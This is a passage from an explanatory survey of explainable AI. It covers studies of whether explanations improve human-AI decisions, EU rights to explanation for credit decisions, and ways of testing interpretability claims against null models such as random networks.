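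Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made the stricter comparison in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* In most earlier studies, the AI was much more accurate than the participants, who would have done best by always following it. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate. In one, roughly 100 people per condition judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was positive or negative, with advice from a model that was right on 84% of them.

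Unaided participants got 82% right. Participants who saw the model's advice and its level of confidence got 89%, which was better than either people or the model alone. When LIME also highlighted the words behind the advice, they got 88%, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or law school admission questions either. The researchers also tried explanations prepared by a person, in case the automatic ones were poor, but these did not raise accuracy significantly.

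The averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose a model gives good advice on 84 of 100 loan applications. Without explanations, an officer follows 80 of the 84 good recommendations and rejects 8 of the 16 bad ones, and so decides 88 cases correctly. Explanations make the advice more convincing, so the officer now follows 82 of the good recommendations but rejects only 6 of the bad ones. The total is still 88, so the lender would see no change in accuracy even though its officers would catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

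A much larger body of evidence now supports the same conclusion. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no support. The improvement over predictions alone was 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), in studies with 7,706 participants. Participants' accuracy on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 there would be about half a percentage point.

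Even this estimate may be too high, because the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but 0.05, and no longer statistically significant, in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between the effects of feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals. The analysis left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, so it measures how explanations affect decisions, not understanding of the model.

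Even if explanations help only a little on average, they may help in some tasks and do nothing in others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments to measure how much useful information explanations added to what participants already knew. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's ability to spot deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations told them little they hadn't already worked out. This makes sense because most readers can tell whether a reviewer liked a beer, whereas unaided participants in one earlier study of deceptive reviews scored only 51.1%. The reanalysis suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply the information they lack.

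Results in medicine are similarly mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In some studies, clinicians trusted the AI less after it explained incorrect advice, which is desirable. In a study reported by DHInsights, accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations written by a language model and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, though the difference was not significant. Trained clinicians in that study were fairly resistant to explanations that contradicted their own judgement.

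Language models can make almost any prediction sound reasonable, so their explanations may be more likely to persuade people to accept bad advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested AI predictions shown alone, with neutral explanations, and with explanations designed for a low or an extreme level of persuasion. When shown only the prediction, 24 of 80 participants (30%) were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower at both levels of persuasion. This exploratory comparison does not support making explanations as convincing as possible.

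### Whether feedback makes explanations useful

Participants may gain little from explanations because they rarely find out when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The researchers measured synergy, which is how much better people and AI did together than the better of the two did alone.

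With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations, meaning that people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. With both explanations and feedback, synergy was 0.30, but the plausible range was −0.18 to 0.48. None of the 74 studies varied only feedback, so the studies that provided it may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues call their results "by no means definitive" and recommend experiments that vary feedback directly.

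Synergy also doesn't measure what the explanation itself contributes. In the beer review experiment, participants got feedback after every review, and those who saw LIME's explanations scored 88%, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for unaided people. This counts as positive synergy, even though participants who had the AI's help without the explanations did just as well.

Loan officers would struggle to get such feedback anyway. A borrower may take years to default, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

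Explanations can also help people decide when to use an AI. In two experiments reported in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts with a financial incentive to do well could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. A lender whose officers choose which applications to leave to the model might benefit in the same way from a good global surrogate, even if explanations of individual decisions don't help.

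### People affected by a decision

The lender has already decided by the time a refused applicant gets an explanation, so the applicant isn't choosing whether to follow the model's advice. Studies of classification accuracy don't measure whether an explanation helps someone contest a decision or improve the next application. In Haag's analysis, counterfactuals had an effect of −0.02 on accuracy compared with predictions alone. This is a reason not to expect them to make loan officers more accurate, but it doesn't show whether they help applicants qualify next time.

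Some evidence suggests that explanations can help laypeople understand technical material. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with AI recommendations. Their final answers agreed with the experts' more often when the recommendation came with an explanation. But these participants were trying to use the AI to reach a correct answer, whereas the applicant may be trying to show that the AI was wrong.

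Sokol and Flach distinguish between functional and structural understanding. A person has a functional understanding of a light switch if they know that flipping it turns on the lamp, and a structural understanding if they know how the circuit works. Telling a loan applicant "With €5,000 less debt you would have qualified" gives them a functional understanding of one way to get the loan. To argue that the lender relied on something it shouldn't have, the applicant needs at least some structural understanding.

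### What European law requires

European law gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to an explanation, whether or not explanations have been shown to help. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in its February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including most systems used for credit scoring of individuals. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right has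 exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 relies on that definition, so the proposal could also delay when a refused applicant can use it.

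Neither right prescribes a particular method of explanation. Since handing over the algorithm is not enough, a lender has to simplify a complicated model, and a surrogate is one way to do that. But the ruling also requires the lender to describe the procedure it actually applied. A surrogate that leaves out a postcode the black box uses is unlikely to meet that standard, even if its fidelity is high.

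A lender could make a stronger case by changing each input on the applicant's form and checking that the black box responds as the surrogate predicts. The lender could also offer a counterfactual it has tested on the black box, which is close to what the judges suggested. With an interpretable model, the lender could describe the procedure directly, but would still have to use terms the applicant can follow.

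Article 86 may also require information that no surrogate contains. If a loan officer saw the model's score and then made the decision, the applicant is entitled to know what part the score played. A surrogate can describe how the model reached a score of 580, but the lender would have to ask the officer, or check the officer's notes, to find out how much the score affected the decision.

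## Can an explanation be tested like a scientific hypothesis?

Scientists take a hypothesis seriously when it has survived a test it could have failed. One such test for an explanation method is to run it on an untrained network, which serves as a null model, a comparison system known to lack what the researcher is looking for. If the result looks as convincing as the explanation of the trained network, then looking convincing is no evidence of what the trained network learned.

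### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested the saliency maps of image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the maps before and after. The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM changed, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a classifier.

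The outline of a bird stayed visible in the integrated gradients maps after several rounds of randomisation, although the correlation between the old and new scores, counting their signs, fell to zero almost immediately. Somebody judging the maps by eye would have missed this change. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the picture stays visible even when the slopes are meaningless.

The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. An explanation that stays the same for such a network can't be about the link between images and their correct labels.

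Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the outcome depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so the maps for a trained and a random network may both highlight it, even with a good method. They trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. Its maps therefore depend on the network for at least some tasks. But most users have ordinary photographs of a single object, for which the original warning still applies.

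Researchers have since found the same problem in methods that look inside language models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained and random models. Another language model described when each feature learned by an autoencoder was active, and the researchers scored how well the description identified the text that activated the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and random models when the models were large, but trained models scored higher among smaller ones.

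A likely reason is that each word enters the network as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers preserve some of that pattern. A unit that responds only to the word "loan" is easy to describe in any network. When Heap and colleagues gave each word fresh random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. They also found that units in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models but mostly to one or a few words in random models, a difference the scores did not reflect.

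In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They compared these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones on four standard measures, each with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
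| Ease of describing the units | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions could still learn something. In one, each unit's direction could drift from its random starting point until their cosine similarity fell to 0.8, which leaves 36% of its squared length free to change. So the comparison shows that the rest of the training hardly improves the scores, not that autoencoders learn nothing. A test on artificial data with 3,200 known features is more damaging. Three of the four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

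Another method starts with an algorithm that the network might be following and looks for a translation between the algorithm's steps and the network's activity. Researchers then swap in the activity from a different input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. In their experiments, an algorithm for choosing the right one of two names matched language models with random weights 100% of the time.

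This happens because the match can come from the translation rather than the network, just as someone who writes the codebook after seeing a string of random letters can find any text in it. Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, but this assumes that the network stores information linearly. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler translations were enough as training went on, which suggests that the complexity of the translation carries some information, but there is no principled rule for how much complexity to allow.

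### Explanations as answers to stated questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) offers a common framework for these failures. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it had tested a great many spots without correcting for their number. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of pure noise produce about 50 false discoveries.

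The framework treats every explanation as a surrogate, in a wider sense than a model fitted to outputs. A surrogate here is any simpler model that answers a chosen set of questions about the network. Three choices define the task:

- μ is the distribution of questions, which sets what the explanation must answer and how much each question counts.
- E is the set of allowed explanations, such as short rule lists or weighted sums.
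- D measures the error of an answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = average of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q) over questions q drawn from μ

The best explanation is the one in E with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that risk, ignoring harmless differences such as relabelling.

LIME fits this description. Each question is what the black box outputs for some variation on the applicant. The distribution μ gives more weight to variations close to the applicant, E contains weighted sums with a limited number of terms, and D is the squared difference. For the applicant with a steady job and a clean record, LIME gave each feature a weight of 0.58 when nearby variations counted more and 0.40 when all four counted equally. The 0.40 surrogate differs from every output by 0.15, so its risk is 0.0225 under either μ. The 0.58 surrogate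 has a risk of 0.011 when nearby variations count more and 0.044 when all four count equally. Each surrogate is the better explanation under the μ used to fit it, so we can't say which is better overall until someone specifies which questions matter.

A probe fits it too. If the probe is meant to detect positive film reviews, each question asks for a review's correct label, E contains weighted sums of the network's activity, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk is the probe's error rate. None of these questions is about what the network would do without the information, so a low risk doesn't show that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in brain research. Scientists can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that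 activity predicts how people categorise the object.

This formulation helps separate four problems. A researcher may have asked too few questions to estimate the risk accurately. Even the best explanation in E may have a high risk, like a straight line fitted to a sharp curve. The questions may not match the claim, as when a researcher cites a probe as proof that a network uses a concept. Finally, several incompatible explanations may share the lowest risk, in which case more questions of the same kind won't help.

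### A probe compared with random networks

Suppose a researcher's probe classifies 82% of film reviews correctly from a trained network's activity. Guessing would get 50%, so the network seems to add 32 points. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on 20 copies of the network with random weights. These probes average 66%, and none reaches 82%.

If training made no difference, each of the 21 networks would be equally likely to come first, so the trained one would do so with probability 1/21. The general formula in "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" is

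p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

which gives (1 + 0)/(1 + 20), or about 0.048. The result just passes the usual 5% threshold, but the effect is 16 points, not 32. The other 16 come from information that was already in the words and survived the random layers.

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. If training had no effect and the layers behave independently, a researcher who tests 12 layers separately has about a 44% chance of getting that value at least once. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 corrects for this, but the researcher then needs at least 239 random networks to reach the lower threshold.

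The paper reports a real version of this test with BERT, an older language model, and 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better on the trained model than on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better on the trained model only at the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it comes from the words themselves.

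The choice of null model determines what a test can show. In a third test, the researchers kept a model's learned word representations and randomised only the layers above them. Before those layers, a probe could already predict a place's location from its name with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers did clearly better. Comparison with a fully random network would have shown only whether training mattered at all, not whether these layers contributed anything.

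### Two components that can each do the job

Random networks can show that an explanation is worthless, but they don't help to choose between good ones. Suppose a lender's network refuses anyone with a missed payment. Two components, A and B, each switch on when there is a missed payment, and the network refuses if either is on. Removing either one alone changes no decisions, because the other still triggers the refusal.

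A common way to test a circuit, the part of a network thought to perform a task, is to remove everything outside it and check that the output stays the same. If part A alone, part B alone, and the two together each preserve the output, all three circuits pass with zero risk, so the evidence doesn't single out one mechanism.

The researcher can separate them by asking what happens when somebody switches a component on or off.

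| Applicant and change | Network | "A alone" predicts | "B alone" predicts | "A and B" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, no change | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missed payment, A off | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |
| Missed payment, B off | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| No missed payment, A on | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| No missed payment, B on | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Refuse |

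Only "A and B" remains. When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it, and dropping questions has the reverse effect.

The answer is still unique only among the explanations the researcher allowed. Suppose B were a backup that switched on only when A failed to. Every output in the table would stay the same, because the network would still refuse whenever the applicant had a missed payment or somebody switched a component on. To tell the two networks apart, the researcher would have to record B's activity while leaving A alone.

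Backups of this kind are a real difficulty. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable some of a language model's attention heads, later components partly compensate. They also describe how neuroscientists found redundancy in the brains of mice that were preparing to move. When the scientists briefly silenced the relevant brain area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could therefore maintain the movement plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

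Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit a very small network. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its outputs perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to locate them in the network, including perfect matches for both.

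Rival explanations can easily fit XOR because it has only four combinations of inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Nobody can do a full count for a large language model, and the researchers accept that their results may not carry over to such models. They reasonably add that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

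### Realists, simplicity and pragmatists

A realist, who thinks the network runs one particular algorithm, can point out that the lender's network does contain two working components, even if a poor test suggests otherwise. "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" doesn't dispute this, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability matters even more on this view. The fact that a true algorithm exists is not evidence that any particular published circuit describes it.

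Others would choose the simplest explanation, or the one that scores best on a wider list of explanatory virtues. In the lender's network, "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple, because swapping the two components leaves the network unchanged. Both are also simpler than the correct answer, "A and B", so choosing the simplest explanation would rule it out. Simplicity is more useful for ruling out needlessly elaborate explanations, such as the unlimited translations that matched random networks. Even there, Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different explanation because it has one extra component.

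Pragmatists can accept several explanations of the same thing if each one works. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. A branch manager could use the explanation "A alone" to forecast every refusal. But an engineer who deletes A to stop the network from using missed payments will find that nothing changes.

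A practical test also needs a null model. Suppose loan officers catch more wrong refusals when they see explanations. The lender could show a second group of officers explanations taken from other applicants' cases. If those officers improved just as much, the benefit probably came from slowing down and looking again, not from the content of the explanations.

The paper acknowledges limits to its framework. A researcher can still choose questions, allowed explanations and an error measure that favour a preferred result, but must state those choices so that readers can see they are assumptions. The framework isn't meant for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses instead of testing them, or for studies of what people understand. In large networks, redundant routes may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them. The paper also says that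 Bordt and colleagues' view of explanations as statistics is compatible with its own, but only for questions that don't involve interventions.

### Putting published explanations at risk

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three strict standards. The circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model, removing it should destroy the ability, and none of its connections should be unnecessary. The two circuits that researchers had written into a network by hand met all three standards. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one met two standards, one met one, and two met none. The discovered circuits were still far better than random parts of the model.

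A circuit passes these tests unless the data show a fault, so it passes more easily when the sample is small. Failing is therefore stronger evidence than passing. In the lender's network, "A alone" would fail the second standard, because the refusals continue after A is removed.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out how large a sample such experiments need. To estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to run

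n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

interventions. For a margin of two percentage points and 95% confidence, that is about 4,600. The guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, so Asiaee also provides intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. They show how precisely a researcher knows an explanation's score, but a rival explanation could have the same score.

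Researchers can also change the claim after seeing the result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical pass marks before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. Its own failures were useful, and one showed that, near the end of training, a common shortcut for estimating the effect of an intervention gave estimates that ran opposite to the measured effects.

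Explanations written in ordinary language can also fail such tests. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as a description that predicts a model's output, and regard a saliency map as only a measurement. They studied a model that assigns risk scores to patches of tissue from bowel cancer patients. Their explanation, drawn from earlier analyses, was that aggressive tumour tissue and invasion of fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

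To test this, they moved a viewing window slightly across the tissue to include one more feature. Fat cells mixed with tumour cells raised the score, as predicted. Healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the explanation, and the researchers often saw the same effect elsewhere. Immune cells raised the score in one place but appeared alongside low scores in many others. Moving the window also removes some tissue at the opposite edge, so these weren't perfectly controlled experiments, but the explanation clearly needed revising.

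The researchers then gave several explanations to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to predict from a description of each patch whether the risk score was high or low. In the table, guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 patches with extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
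| Immune cells raise it, tumour cells lower it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour cells raise it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The camel explanation serves as a null model, and both sensible explanations beat it. But the detailed one did no better than a single sentence about tumour and immune cells, and its score did not reveal that the claim about healthy glands was wrong. Schirris and colleagues tested only one model on a small dataset, and GPT-4o's mistakes may have obscured differences between the explanations. The moving window was a better test for finding a specific error.

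*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations could help evaluate models, but only if claims about a model's workings are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many such claims are not yet reproducible. The paper cites a feature associated with refusing requests, which researchers found in chat conversations but which didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

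The paper's main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. A researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could stand for "doctor", which would suggest bias, or for "male", which would not. More sentences about male doctors can't show which explanation is right. The researcher needs a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor, or a doctor who is a woman, because the two explanations predict different things only in those cases.
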